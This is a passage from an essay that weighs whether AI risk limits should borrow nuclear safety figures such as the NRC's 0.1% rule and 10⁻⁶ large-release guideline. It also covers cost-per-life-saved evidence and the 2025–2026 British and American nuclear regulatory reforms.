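Some of the proposals came with a derivation. The Atomic Industrial Forum wanted an accident as bad as Three Mile Island to happen at most about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to build, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year. Engineers at General Atomics, a reactor company, reckoned that an accident with a frequency below 10⁻⁶ per reactor per year was 99% certain never to happen during the expected lifetime of the whole American nuclear programme. That implies a programme of about 10,000 reactor-years, since 10,000 × 10⁻⁶ gives a 1% chance.

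These reasons are real, but they depend on the number of reactors. A country that planned ten times as many would need a limit ten times stricter to get the same assurance. General Atomics also offered two versions of its line for societal risk. At a frequency of 10⁻⁴, one allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and the other allowed 0.1. The company described them as two different policies, and the choice between them could not be made on engineering grounds.

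The advisory committee had a better argument in 1980, when it compared reactors with coal. It estimated that a coal plant's air pollution causes between 10 and 200 deaths for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large reactor generates in a year. It proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount of electricity, and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people quickly by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000. The coal comparison at least explains why the limit was 10 deaths rather than 1,000, but the choice of 1.2 as the exponent, rather than 1.1 or 1.5, is harder to defend.

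### The 0.1% rule

After two workshops, a draft for public comment and a two-year trial, the NRC adopted its final policy in August 1986. The policy said that nuclear plants should impose no significant additional risk on any individual, and that their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The agency expressed these goals numerically as fractions of the risks people already face. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from other causes.

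With round figures for American background risks, the calculation is:

- Prompt death: 5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year
- Cancer death: 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year

Later guidance that the NRC endorsed uses these two results. However, *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* notes that the conversion relies on background risks from the 1980s, which nobody has since revised.

The Commission, the appointed members who run the NRC, chose 0.1% because it thought the ratio low enough that people who lived or worked near a plant would have no special concern about it. It also conceded that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so it knew that a somewhat different number would have served as well.

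This concession is not enough to sustain the objection, because the exact value of a limit can be arbitrary even when the range around it is not. A town that sets a 30 mph limit outside a school can show that 30 is better than 70, even if it cannot show that 30 is better than 29 or 32. Under the Commission's reasoning, a limit of 0.2% would probably have been acceptable, but one of 50% would not. A limit for AI in a similarly defensible range would be far better than no limit.

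Still, people can reasonably dispute the 0.1% rule. Its strictness depends partly on the area over which the risk is averaged. The 1982 draft averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, most of whom live too far away to receive much radiation, so the average was easier to keep low. The final policy used ten miles, as the advisory committee had recommended, which made the rule stricter without changing the percentage. The rule also doesn't account for how many other hazards are allowed a similar increase, and a thousand hazards adding 0.1% each would double the background risk.

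The rule also leaves out several kinds of harm. It limits the risk to an average neighbour, so it permits the same frequency of accidents whether a plant has 100 neighbours or 100,000. It puts no limit on contaminated land, although the Chernobyl accident displaced roughly 350,000 people. NRC staff considered a goal for land contamination in 2000 and advised against it because the tools for predicting such damage were too weak. The 1983 trial version excluded sabotage, on the ground that nobody had a basis for measuring the risk.

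An advocate of levelling up could accept all of this and reply that the 0.1% rule still provides a reason for the limit, which many limits lack. This reply has some force, but advocates usually want to borrow the figure for the frequency of large releases, and the history of that figure gives it much weaker support.

### What happened to the large-release guideline

The 1982 draft and the 1983 trial version had no guideline on large releases. The advisory committee recommended one in an April 1986 letter. Four months later the final policy proposed, for further staff study, that a large release should happen less than once per million reactor-years. The figure that outsiders now quote as the American standard therefore did not go through the public comment and two-year trial that the rest of the policy did.

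Nobody had defined a large release either, and the staff spent years trying to. In 1989 they proposed counting as large any release that could cause an early death outside the plant. The Commission wanted a definition that did not depend on a plant's surroundings. In a June 1990 memorandum, the NRC acknowledged that 10⁻⁶ was stricter than the 0.1% goals, but thought the difference was within a factor of ten. That December the agency's executive director was still recommending more work on a definition. *Formulation of a Large Release Definition and Supporting Rationale* (Taylor, 1990) set out two alternatives. In 1992 the staff tried a definition without a quantity, which covered severe core damage combined with a breach of the cooling system and an early failure or bypass of the containment building. David Ward, the advisory committee's chairman, supported using it on a trial basis.

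The staff tested candidate definitions on a representative site and concluded that, with a frequency of 10⁻⁶, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the 0.1% goals. They recommended abandoning the attempt, and the Commission agreed on June 10, 1993, according to a later staff paper (NRC, 1998).

The mismatch could arise because the risk to neighbours depends on what counts as a large release. A neighbour's yearly risk is the frequency of large releases multiplied by the chance that a release kills that neighbour. If every large release killed everyone within a mile, a frequency of 10⁻⁶ would make each neighbour's risk 10⁻⁶ a year, twice the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that the 0.1% rule allows. Real releases would kill far fewer, because the wind carries radioactivity over only part of the area and many people have time to leave. If "large" covers any release that might kill one neighbour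 in a thousand, the same frequency gives a risk of 10⁻⁹, 500 times lower than the rule allows. The Commission had endorsed the 10⁻⁶ frequency without knowing which of these risks it implied.

For operating plants the staff instead proposed a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ and a chance of no more than one in ten that the containment would then fail. Together these allow a release once in 100,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁵), ten times as often as the guideline of 10⁻⁶. In 1997 the staff also reached 10⁻⁵ by using existing risk assessments to estimate how often a large early release could happen before a plant broke the 0.1% rule for prompt deaths. So 10⁻⁵ is the American figure that follows from a stated principle, which the stricter 10⁻⁶ did not fit.

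The stricter figure nevertheless remains in the policy statement, which has not changed since 1986. In 2000 the staff proposed deleting it, and the Commission agreed in principle but then declined to issue the revised text. Designers of new reactors still work to the 10⁻⁶ figure, but under a 2012 decision regulators stop using it by the time a plant first loads fuel.

Writers on AI have cited the number without this background. Behrens and Özcan describe 10⁻⁶ as a level the NRC requires operators to demonstrate. But the NRC said in the policy itself that the goals did not replace its regulations, and in 1990 it added that estimates of reactor risk were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements.

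This history supports the objection much more strongly against the American 10⁻⁶ than against 10⁻⁵. It also poses a particular problem for levelling up, because always choosing the strictest figure would have meant choosing the one with less reasoning behind it.

A stricter nuclear goal can still have good grounds. Many countries with a large-release limit define "large" by the amount of radioactive caesium, often 100 terabecquerels, because a release of that size could make land uninhabitable for years. Their limits guard against mass relocation, which the American rule does not cover, and a regulator who counts an extra harm has a good reason to be stricter. A defender of the French or Russian 10⁻⁷ would have to make that case from French or Russian evidence. Even a successful case would concern contaminated towns and farmland, and would give little guidance on how much risk people should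 accept from AI.

### Agreement among copies

A limit that came out of one country's history might seem less arbitrary if other countries agree on it. In 1988 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposed a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ for existing plants and 10⁻⁵ for future ones, with large releases at least ten times rarer than core damage. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists the group's figures as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, and the national goals it gives are all within a factor of ten of these.

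Almost all of these are whole powers of ten, and the figures for core damage and large release usually differ by exactly a factor of ten. Separate calculations for different reactors, populations and definitions would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so the figures look more like variations on a shared template.

Koessler and colleagues identify three ways in which regulators have decided how much risk is acceptable. Some look at the risks people accept in everyday life, some borrow from other industries or jurisdictions, and some weigh costs against benefits. Across industries, they found that most regulators appear to have reviewed existing limits and copied them, and that few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping is the best-known exception, but its regulators also borrowed their benchmark. They estimated how much economic benefit aviation produces for each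 death it causes, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. They chose aviation because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record.

Copied limits add little evidence, however many there are. Suppose a regulator who works out a limit from scratch is three times as likely to choose 10⁻⁶ when it is the right level as when it is not. If five regulators independently choose 10⁻⁶, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is right by 3⁵, or 243. If four of them copied the fifth, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 3, even though the number of regulators is the same.

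Regulators rarely copy a limit blindly. A regulator who reviews a foreign limit and could have rejected it adds some evidence by keeping it. If each of the four copiers' decisions multiplied the odds by 1.2, the total would be about 6, which is twice the figure for one opinion but far below 243. A copied limit can also be correct, since regulators may copy it because its original authors argued for it well, but the argument still has to come from those authors.

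Long use can also show that a limit is achievable. When the NRC reviewed risk assessments for a sample of plants, it found that the plants did better than the 0.1% goals required, so the goals are achievable for reactors. A regulator might reasonably prefer a target that an industry has worked under to one that nobody has tried. However, the NRC said the margin might or might not mean that its regulations were too conservative.

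### Which limit is the strictest?

A regulator that decides to adopt the strictest limit anyway must first find out which one that is. Among the nuclear goals for large releases, which differ by up to a hundredfold, the French and Russian 10⁻⁷ is the lowest. But the Swiss limit for hazardous installations gets stricter as the number of deaths rises. It is a hundred times looser than the French goal for an accident that kills ten people, equal to it at 100 deaths, and a hundred times stricter at 1,000 deaths.

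Whether the French goal or the Swiss limit is stricter depends on how many people a large release would kill, which the French goal does not state. The two also use different units.

The choice is harder still because some of the lowest numbers in regulatory documents were never meant as limits. The Swiss 10⁻¹¹, for example, is the level below which a risk counts as negligible. Guidance for new American reactor designs includes a chart with a point at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per plant-year for a very high radiation dose, but the NRC has warned that the chart does not show regulatory limits. A single agency can also be inconsistent. In 1990 the NRC noticed that its staff had sometimes interpreted the word "credible" in the siting rules as a probability stricter than the large-release guideline, and told them to resolve the discrepancy.

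Advocates can make the choice less arbitrary by naming the limit they mean, such as the lowest large-release goal of any established nuclear regulator, which is 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. They then have to explain why they chose nuclear regulators over the Swiss authorities as the comparison. The obvious reason is severity, but for accidents that kill more than 100 people, that criterion favors the Swiss limit. Choosing the lowest of many uncertain figures also creates a statistical problem.

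The advocates' stronger reply is that the ranking may not matter much in practice. Russell's figures imply a present risk from AI of about one in 1,000 a year. If that is roughly right, AI exceeds every nuclear figure in the range, including the loosest goal for core damage, and a regulator could refuse permission without deciding which limit is strictest. The reply depends on an estimate of AI risk that other people will accept. It also justifies a weaker conclusion than levelling up, which is that AI should satisfy at least the loosest limit for severe accidents. If a developer reduced the risk to 10⁻⁶, the dispute over which limit to apply would return.

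### What tolerated risks reveal

Even a limit with a good history may be a poor guide to how much risk people will accept from something else. Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues examined this problem in *Acceptable Risk* (1981), which grew out of their study for the NRC. They used "bootstrapping" for any method that takes the risks a society has lived with as the standard for new ones.

Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer mentioned earlier, gave the best-known version. In 1969 he argued that a society finds a roughly acceptable balance between each technology's risks and benefits by trial and error, so an analyst can infer that balance from accident statistics. Another version treats nature as the standard. Starr used it too when he set his design target for reactors at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards impose on everybody.

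Fischhoff and his colleagues objected that people live with risks for many reasons besides approval. They may not know about a danger, may lack the power to stop it, or may have no alternative they can afford. A rule that turns past risks into standards would make those risks policy even where people never approved of them. They also argued that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks, and each option has its own risks, costs and benefits. For example, a commuter may accept the risk of a crash when driving to work, but may stop accepting it once a safer train opens that is just as quick and cheap, even though the risk of driving has not changed.

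The criticism helps the case for levelling up in one respect, because if living with a risk does not show approval, a lax railway limit does not show that the public is content with it. But it also applies to the strict limits. A nuclear regulator can demand 10⁻⁷ because engineers know how to build containment structures, and because a country that rejects a reactor can burn coal or gas instead. The limit reflects which reactors the regulator was willing to license given those alternatives. Treating it as the amount of risk that society accepts in general is still bootstrapping, but from the strictest case instead of the average one.

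Deliberate limits do deserve more weight than statistics about what people have put up with. Nobody chose the number of people killed on the roads each year, whereas the NRC debated the 0.1% rule for years and could have picked another percentage. The criticism also applies only partly to the rule's use of background risk. The NRC uses existing accident rates to judge whether a plant would make a noticeable difference to anyone's life, which is sensible even if those rates are far too high, and doesn't assume that Americans approve of them. The weakness is that the permitted risk would rise if the country became more dangerous, so a reactor's neighbours would get less protection because more people were dying in car crashes.

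The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson analysed a closely related mistake, which he called the sheer size fallacy, in *Fallacies of Risk* (2004). It is the argument that people who accept risk X should also accept risk Y because Y is smaller. Defenders of an unpopular technology often argue this way when they compare its risks with those of driving or smoking.

Accepting one risk does not commit a person to accepting every smaller one, for two reasons. First, the two risks are usually not alternatives, so each has to be judged by its own benefits and by whatever could replace it. A person who drives to work benefits from the trip but gets nothing from a neighbour who stores explosives in a garage, even if the explosives are less likely to kill them. Second, risks add up, so someone who accepted every risk smaller than driving would accept many of them, and together they could be far more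 dangerous than driving.

Levelling up reverses the argument. Society refuses a risk of more than 10⁻⁷ from a reactor, the reasoning goes, and the risk from AI is larger, so society should refuse AI. Hansson also lists a converse sheer size fallacy. The reversed inference is unsafe because the benefits may be very different. A patient may refuse a cosmetic operation with a one-in-10,000 chance of death but agree to heart surgery with a one-in-100 chance.

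The two inferences fail in somewhat different ways. A person who keeps accepting small risks accumulates danger, while one who keeps refusing them accumulates lost benefits, and sometimes other dangers that the refused technology would have prevented. When the possible harm is irreversible and the benefits can wait, a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken acceptance. That makes levelling up somewhat safer than the opposite inference, but it still requires showing either that AI offers no more benefit than a reactor does for the same risk, or that AI's benefits would survive a stricter limit.

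The second goal in the NRC's policy makes the comparison these critics ask for. It compares nuclear plants with other ways to generate electricity, which are real alternatives with nearly the same benefit. The advisory committee split in 1986 over whether nuclear power had to be safer than its competitors or only about as safe. But this comparison is specific to electricity. A general-purpose AI system has no obvious equivalent to these alternatives, and Koessler and colleagues think there may be no other industry with benefits comparable to those AI might bring. They conclude that a cost-benefit analysis may be necessary, though difficult.

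### Letting the public decide

Most of those who reject borrowed limits propose setting one through public deliberation instead. Khlaaf and Myers West want elected representatives, regulators and the public to decide how much harm from AI is tolerable, and complain that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the decision. They find support in Starr, who held that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with estimating the risks, and who regarded technical experts in decision-making positions as a mark of an autocratic society. Hansson similarly lists as a "technocratic fallacy" the inference that because scientists are best placed to say how dangerous something is, they should also decide whether it is acceptable.

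*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) turns this division of labour into a procedure. It found that no major framework for regulating AI defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which it applies, which they call a normative act, or a decision about values. Engineers would then test whether a system stays within that limit. Levy and Perl admire the aviation standard of 10⁻⁹ as proof that numerical limits can work for very complex systems, but they do not tell the authority to copy it. Their demonstration concerns automatic braking in cars, and their test measures a system's own errors, not deliberate misuse, so it would cover only some of the harms at issue with frontier AI. Separating the value judgement from the measurement would be useful for the other harms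 too, because it stops a company from adjusting its tolerance after seeing its test results.

Khlaaf and Myers West also say that American safety thresholds have largely come from broad democratic deliberation. The record on nuclear power supports this only in part. The NRC's 1981 workshops included people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and the agency invited comments on its 1982 draft. The advisory committee described choosing safety criteria as a mainly social and political task. But the early numbers came from engineers, regulators' staff and the industry, and appointed commissioners made the final choice. The large-release guideline, which AI writers now borrow, received the least public scrutiny. An objector can fairly say that AI's limit should come from a more open process than the nuclear figures did.

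The most obvious weakness of deliberation is that it is slow. The NRC took seven years to get from the advisory committee's first recommendation in 1979 to the final policy in 1986, and another seven to abandon its attempt to define a large release. Nuclear power had by then been in commercial use for decades and already had a specialised regulator. AI companies will make many decisions about dangerous models in much less time. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, without saying so. Those private decisions will remain in force while a well-considered public limit is being worked out.

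It is also unclear which public should deliberate. The NRC's rule covers people within ten miles of a plant, so a national regulator could claim to act for those at risk, but a failure of advanced AI could harm people anywhere. Citizens of a developer's host country may gain jobs and tax revenue, and they may tolerate a risk that people elsewhere, who face the same danger without those gains, would refuse. An international process might correct for this, but it would take even longer and might not produce a figure.

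A deliberating public's choice would also be somewhat arbitrary. Few people have firm views on whether a risk of one in a million or one in ten million is tolerable, so their answer may depend on which examples the organisers show them. A panel that first hears about nuclear safety goals may choose a lower figure than one that first hears about driving. But deliberation can add a public record of the reasons, including which harms people counted and what benefits they expected in return, so that later critics know what to dispute.

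A borrowed figure could help start such a process. The advisory committee offered its 1980 numbers as a focus for discussion and expected to revise them. A regulator could do the same for AI by publishing a nuclear figure as a draft, stating exactly which events it covers and over what period, and applying it provisionally while the public debates it. The draft would need an expiry date, because the NRC's large-release guideline, which was proposed only for further study, is still in the policy statement four decades later.

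## The case for a common value, even where it loosens strict regimes

A provisional limit for AI would eventually need revising, and the case for strictness assumes that when regimes differ, only the lax ones should change. Many economists reject that assumption because they think a society should spend about the same amount to save a life wherever it can, which means tightening the lax regimes and loosening the strictest. Because their common value is an amount of money per life saved, not a probability, regulators who all followed it could still allow different levels of risk.

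### The exchange argument

Suppose a highway department can save another life for $1 million by installing crash barriers, while a rule on factory emissions costs $100 million for each life it saves. Moving $100 million from emissions to barriers loses one life and saves a hundred, so 99 more people survive for the same spending. Nobody has to put a price on life to see the gain, because the comparison is between lives lost and lives saved.

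The gain shrinks as money moves from the factories to the roads. The department puts its first barriers on the worst bends, so each further life costs more to save. The factories drop their least useful equipment first, so each further cut in their spending does more harm. After a while, saving one more life might cost $2 million on the roads and $60 million in the factories, so moving another $60 million would save thirty lives and lose one. Moving money stops saving lives overall once saving one more life costs the same in both places, say $8 million. By then the factories' rule is looser than it was and the roads' rule is stricter.

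The exchange argument does not determine how much society should spend on safety in total. With a larger combined budget, the two programmes might have reached a common cost of $20 million for the next life saved instead of $8 million, and in neither case would moving money between them save more lives. Choosing between these outcomes requires a value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, both programmes are too lax when saving the next life costs $8 million and too strict when it costs $20 million. Someone can therefore accept the exchange argument and still believe that society spends far too little on safety.

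Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, derives a common value from the choices of a single person. A worker can buy safety by taking a safer job at lower pay or by spending more on health. Both choices should reflect the same value of a statistical life:

VSL = (utility if alive − utility if dead) / expected utility of one more dollar

A worker who demands an extra $1,000 a year to accept an additional one-in-10,000 risk of death has a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. If the same worker could buy an equal reduction in risk from a doctor for $100, the two choices would be inconsistent. The worker could take the riskier job, spend $500 of the extra pay on health, and end up both safer and $500 richer.

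The efficient level of risk is generally not zero, and a field of regulation where saving a life costs far more or less than elsewhere is probably misusing money. But Viscusi's worker knows the risks and agrees to them for pay, while a factory's neighbours may not know the risks or agree to them. Viscusi also notes that estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come mostly from wages, which show what people accept in return for risk, while a policy depends on what they would pay to avoid it. In experiments, the amount people accept may be much larger than the amount they would pay.

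The exchange also depends on moving the money to where it would save more lives. A legislature can shift funds between two programmes in the same budget, but a company that no longer has to install filters keeps the savings, so they don't reach the highway department. Loosening a strict rule then loses the one life without saving the hundred, unless somebody tightens a lax rule at the same time or the savings protect people in some other way.

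### How uneven the spending is

John Morrall, an economist at the US Office of Management and Budget, published the best-known evidence in 1986. His table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, covers 44 rules that American agencies adopted, proposed or rejected between 1967 and 1986. The cost per life saved ranges from $100,000 for safer steering columns in cars to $72 billion for a proposed limit on formaldehyde in workplaces. The median is about $18 million, in 1984 dollars.

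These costs have little to do with how much danger people were in. A rule on aircraft cabin fires addressed a yearly risk of 6.5 in 100 million and saved lives for $200,000 each. A limit on arsenic in workplaces addressed a yearly risk of 1.8 in 1,000, nearly 28,000 times as high, and cost $92.5 million per life saved. A regulator trying to equalise probabilities would have started with the workers exposed to arsenic, even though the cabin rule saved far more lives for the money.

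Tammy Tengs and colleagues covered a wider range of cases in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), gathering published estimates for 587 measures, including medical treatments. They revised the estimates where they could to make the methods comparable. They counted years of life instead of lives, so saving a child counted for more than saving an elderly patient. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, but it was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

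No country could afford to raise all its safety standards to match the costliest of these. At $10 billion per year of life, the entire American output of 1993, roughly $7 trillion, would have bought 700 years of life. The costliest rule in Morrall's table that an agency adopted, a ban on the synthetic hormone DES in cattle feed, cost $132 million per life saved. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) reports 135,928 accidental deaths in the United States in 2014. Preventing all of them at the DES price would have cost $17.9 trillion, more than that year's national output of $17.68 trillion, even before adjusting the price for three decades of inflation.

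Advocates of a nuclear limit for AI want to match a probability, not a cost. But a rule that requires matching the lowest probability at any price will produce costs like these wherever the last reductions in risk are expensive. Advocates can fairly reply that none of Morrall's 44 rules came from the NRC. His table includes limits on uranium mines and mill waste, but it doesn't cover the NRC's goals for reactor accidents, so it cannot show whether those goals waste money.

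Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, criticised such tables in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998) because agencies had never adopted many of the costliest rules in them. Morrall had also replaced some agencies' risk estimates with lower ones and discounted future deaths at 10% a year, so preventing a cancer death thirty years away counted for about a seventeenth as much as preventing a fatal accident today. Correcting for these problems narrows the gap but does not close it. Counting only the 26 rules that agencies adopted lowers the median cost per life saved from $18 million to about $2.3 million, but the range still runs from $100,000 to $132 million. If the DES ban prevents deaths thirty years later and each counts in full, its cost falls to about $7.6 million per life, still 76 times that of the steering columns. Restoring the agencies' own risk estimates would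 narrow the gap further.

Morrall's earlier figures show how much the assumptions matter. *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, a 1981 article by Mendeloff, quotes estimates by Morrall and Ivy Broder for three of the same workplace standards: $4.5 million per life for coke ovens, $3.5 million for acrylonitrile and $20.2 million for arsenic. Morrall's 1986 figures were $61.8 million, $37.6 million and $92.5 million, about five to fourteen times as high. Discounting probably explains much of the change. The tables are good evidence that some rules save lives far more cheaply than others, but a regulator shouldn't rely on any single entry.

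### How strict rules can cost lives

Strict rules can also kill people directly. Broughel and Viscusi mention research on American airport security after September 2001, which made flying less convenient and led some travellers to drive, which is more dangerous. At Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant under construction in England, a consultant on workers' health told Liversedge, in *A new path for nuclear?*, that specifications require very smooth concrete even in underground areas where smoothness hardly matters. Workers have to grind it down, so a rule meant to guard against a remote danger exposes them to silica dust, noise and vibration in their ordinary work. The consultant did not quantify the harm.

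Broughel and Viscusi argue more generally that a regulation above a certain cost per life saved should cause more deaths than it prevents, because regulations cost money, people with less money spend less on their health, and some of them die sooner. Economists can estimate this cutoff by dividing the value of a statistical life by the share of each extra dollar that people spend on health. For example, if people spend ten cents of each dollar on health and $10 million of health spending saves one life, a rule that costs $100 million reduces health spending by $10 million and causes one death. Broughel and Viscusi put the cutoff between $75.4 million and $123.2 million in 2015 dollars, and suggest $100 million as a rule of thumb.

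This partly answers the complaint that money saved on filters never reaches the roads, because people would spend some of it on their own safety. But leaving $100 million with people saves only about one life, compared with the hundred saved by moving it to crash barriers.

The link between income and mortality is also uncertain. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, objected that early versions of this argument treated a correlation as a cause. Direct studies of income and mortality give much lower cutoffs, between $8 million and $26 million, but Broughel and Viscusi think these are too low because illness also makes people poorer. Their own method avoids that problem by relying on theory. The studies they review have mixed results. One found that mortality fell by 2% in American counties four or more years after a tribal casino opened, while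 a study of Swedish lottery winners found no effect of wealth on adult mortality.

Even if the cutoff is right, few rules exceed it. After adjustment for inflation, five of the 26 adopted rules in Morrall's table cost more than $100 million per life saved, and perhaps none would if future deaths were counted in full. Broughel and Viscusi compared the cutoff with average estimates for nine recent air pollution rules and found that all nine should reduce deaths on balance, though they doubt those estimates. A rule below the cutoff can still fail a cost-benefit test, since it may cost several times the value of a statistical life per death prevented.

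Mendeloff argues that an agency that can only regulate strictly will regulate fewer hazards, because a very strict standard needs more evidence to survive in court, takes more staff time and attracts more lawsuits from industry. By 1981 the US workplace safety agency had issued rules on 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding, while a government research institute had recommended more than thirty further limits that the agency had not addressed. The Environmental Protection Agency had a legal duty to protect health from hazardous air pollutants regardless of cost, and had regulated four of them.

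He compares one new standard a year that cuts exposure by 95% with five that each cut it by 50%. If each substance would otherwise kill 100 people and deaths fall in proportion to exposure, the strict policy saves 95 lives and the broader one saves 250. The broader policy probably also costs less per life saved, because the last reductions in exposure are usually the most expensive.

If Mendeloff is right, the strict regimes help to cause the lax ones, and applying the strictest limit everywhere could leave more hazards without any limit. An AI regulator that could approve only models with a proven risk below 10⁻⁷ might spend years in court over the first one. But Mendeloff concedes that the evidence that strictness has caused deaths is much weaker than the logic. He lists other causes of delay, including staff shortages and scientific uncertainty. He also wanted agencies to issue more rules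 as they made each one less strict, and criticised the Reagan administration for loosening rules without issuing more.

### Britain reconsiders tolerable risk

The British and American governments have both begun to loosen parts of nuclear regulation, and Britain's plan is closer to what economists recommend. In November 2025 a British government taskforce led by Fingleton reported that regulators often made decisions out of proportion to the risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) gives the example of the target for how much radiation a plant's neighbours receive in normal operation.

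The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts from the usual British view that a yearly risk of death of 10⁻⁶ is broadly acceptable. It then assumes that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose, by 5 × 10⁻⁵ for each millisievert (mSv), a unit of radiation dose. This is the linear no-threshold model, and it gives a target of:

10⁻⁶ / (5 × 10⁻⁵ per mSv) = 0.02 mSv a year

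The legal limit on the public's radiation dose is 1 mSv a year, and ONR's target is 0.02 mSv. A single transatlantic flight delivers four times the target, and the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, nearly all of it from nature and medicine. ONR does not formally require plants to meet the target, but Fingleton found that both companies and inspectors treat it as a requirement. ONR also lowered its dose targets in 2006 because the industry's doses had fallen, although estimates of the risk had barely changed.

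According to Fingleton, the expensive air filters added to one reactor design during its British review reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means 0.0001 mSv a year for a member of the public, then under the linear model the filters reduce that person's risk of death by 5 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Even if 10,000 neighbours received that benefit for sixty years, the filters would prevent 0.003 deaths, worth about $30,000 at $10 million per life.

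Fingleton wanted the government, not regulators, to define tolerable risk by June 2026. Regulators would then normally treat any risk below the broadly acceptable level as low enough to satisfy ALARP. He also wanted wider use of cost-benefit analysis and a clearer legal test for when a safety measure costs too much. In practice, operators near the upper limit have had to spend up to ten times what a measure is worth. However, his detailed complaint is about routine doses. He says some other targets reflect the potential for large accidents and public concern about them, and he asks only that regulators review whether those targets are proportionate.

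Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, policy researchers at the University of Sussex, object in nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms rest on assumption, play down safety risks and never compare nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They suspect the reforms are motivated by a wish to sustain Britain's nuclear submarine programme. Their point about alternatives is damaging because the review openly took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. Loosening nuclear rules could save lives if the extra reactors replaced coal or gas, but the case for it is much weaker if they replaced wind farms.

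The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026 and promised, in *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 without compromising safety. On tolerable risk, ministers told Parliament that an independent expert panel would review how regulators and industry interpret the existing framework, which is more cautious than the new definition Fingleton asked for. ONR consulted on its safety principles until 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). In World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), ONR's chief executive said the regulator was becoming more agile while remaining "unwavering on safety".

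### The United States drops a duty and keeps its limits

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the order required the agency to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, the duty to reduce doses further wherever that is reasonable. It also required the agency to consider "determinate radiation limits", meaning a dose below which radiation counts as safe. The NRC's July 2026 proposal kept the linear model and rejected a safe threshold for cancer because the science did not support one, but it would abolish ALARA.

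The main dose limits would stay the same, at 5 rem (50 mSv) a year for workers and 0.1 rem (1 mSv) for the public. One exception, described in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, would let some workers receive 10 rem in a year if they stayed within 25 rem over five years. Operators would also have to take precautions as expected doses approached the limits. The agency's reasons, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), were that nobody knew how much reduction was enough, inspectors enforced the duty subjectively, and companies spent money without making anyone meaningfully safer.

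The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a road with a 55 mph limit where drivers must also go as slowly as reasonably achievable. Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that ALARA may be imperfect but has kept doses very low, and that the NRC's own models imply that low doses do harm. The arithmetic supports his point about harm. At the British conversion rate, the public limit of 1 mSv corresponds to a yearly risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the level that British regulators consider broadly acceptable. Each year of exposure at the 5 rem limit for workers would add a one-in-400 chance of fatal cancer.

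Actual doses are far lower than the limits, and the industry's trade association said companies would not let them rise that far (Los Angeles Times, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a landmark radiation*, 2026). Working in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive, so operators have a reason to keep doses down even without a legal duty. It is therefore unclear how much doses would rise.

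Economists should have mixed feelings about the proposal. A duty to keep reducing doses with no stopping point can waste a great deal of money, but a fixed limit with no duty to go below it lets operators ignore reductions that cost almost nothing. Under the exchange argument, operators would still have the duty, but it would cover only reductions that cost less per life saved than the common value, and they would have to make every one of those. Britain's proposal for more cost-benefit analysis is closer to this approach.

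ALARA also differs from the large-release goal that AI writers want to borrow, because it applies mainly to the doses people receive in ordinary work and operation, while the goal concerns severe accidents. The NRC could abolish ALARA without changing either of its large-release figures, so the proposal is weak evidence that Americans now consider the nuclear accident goals too strict.

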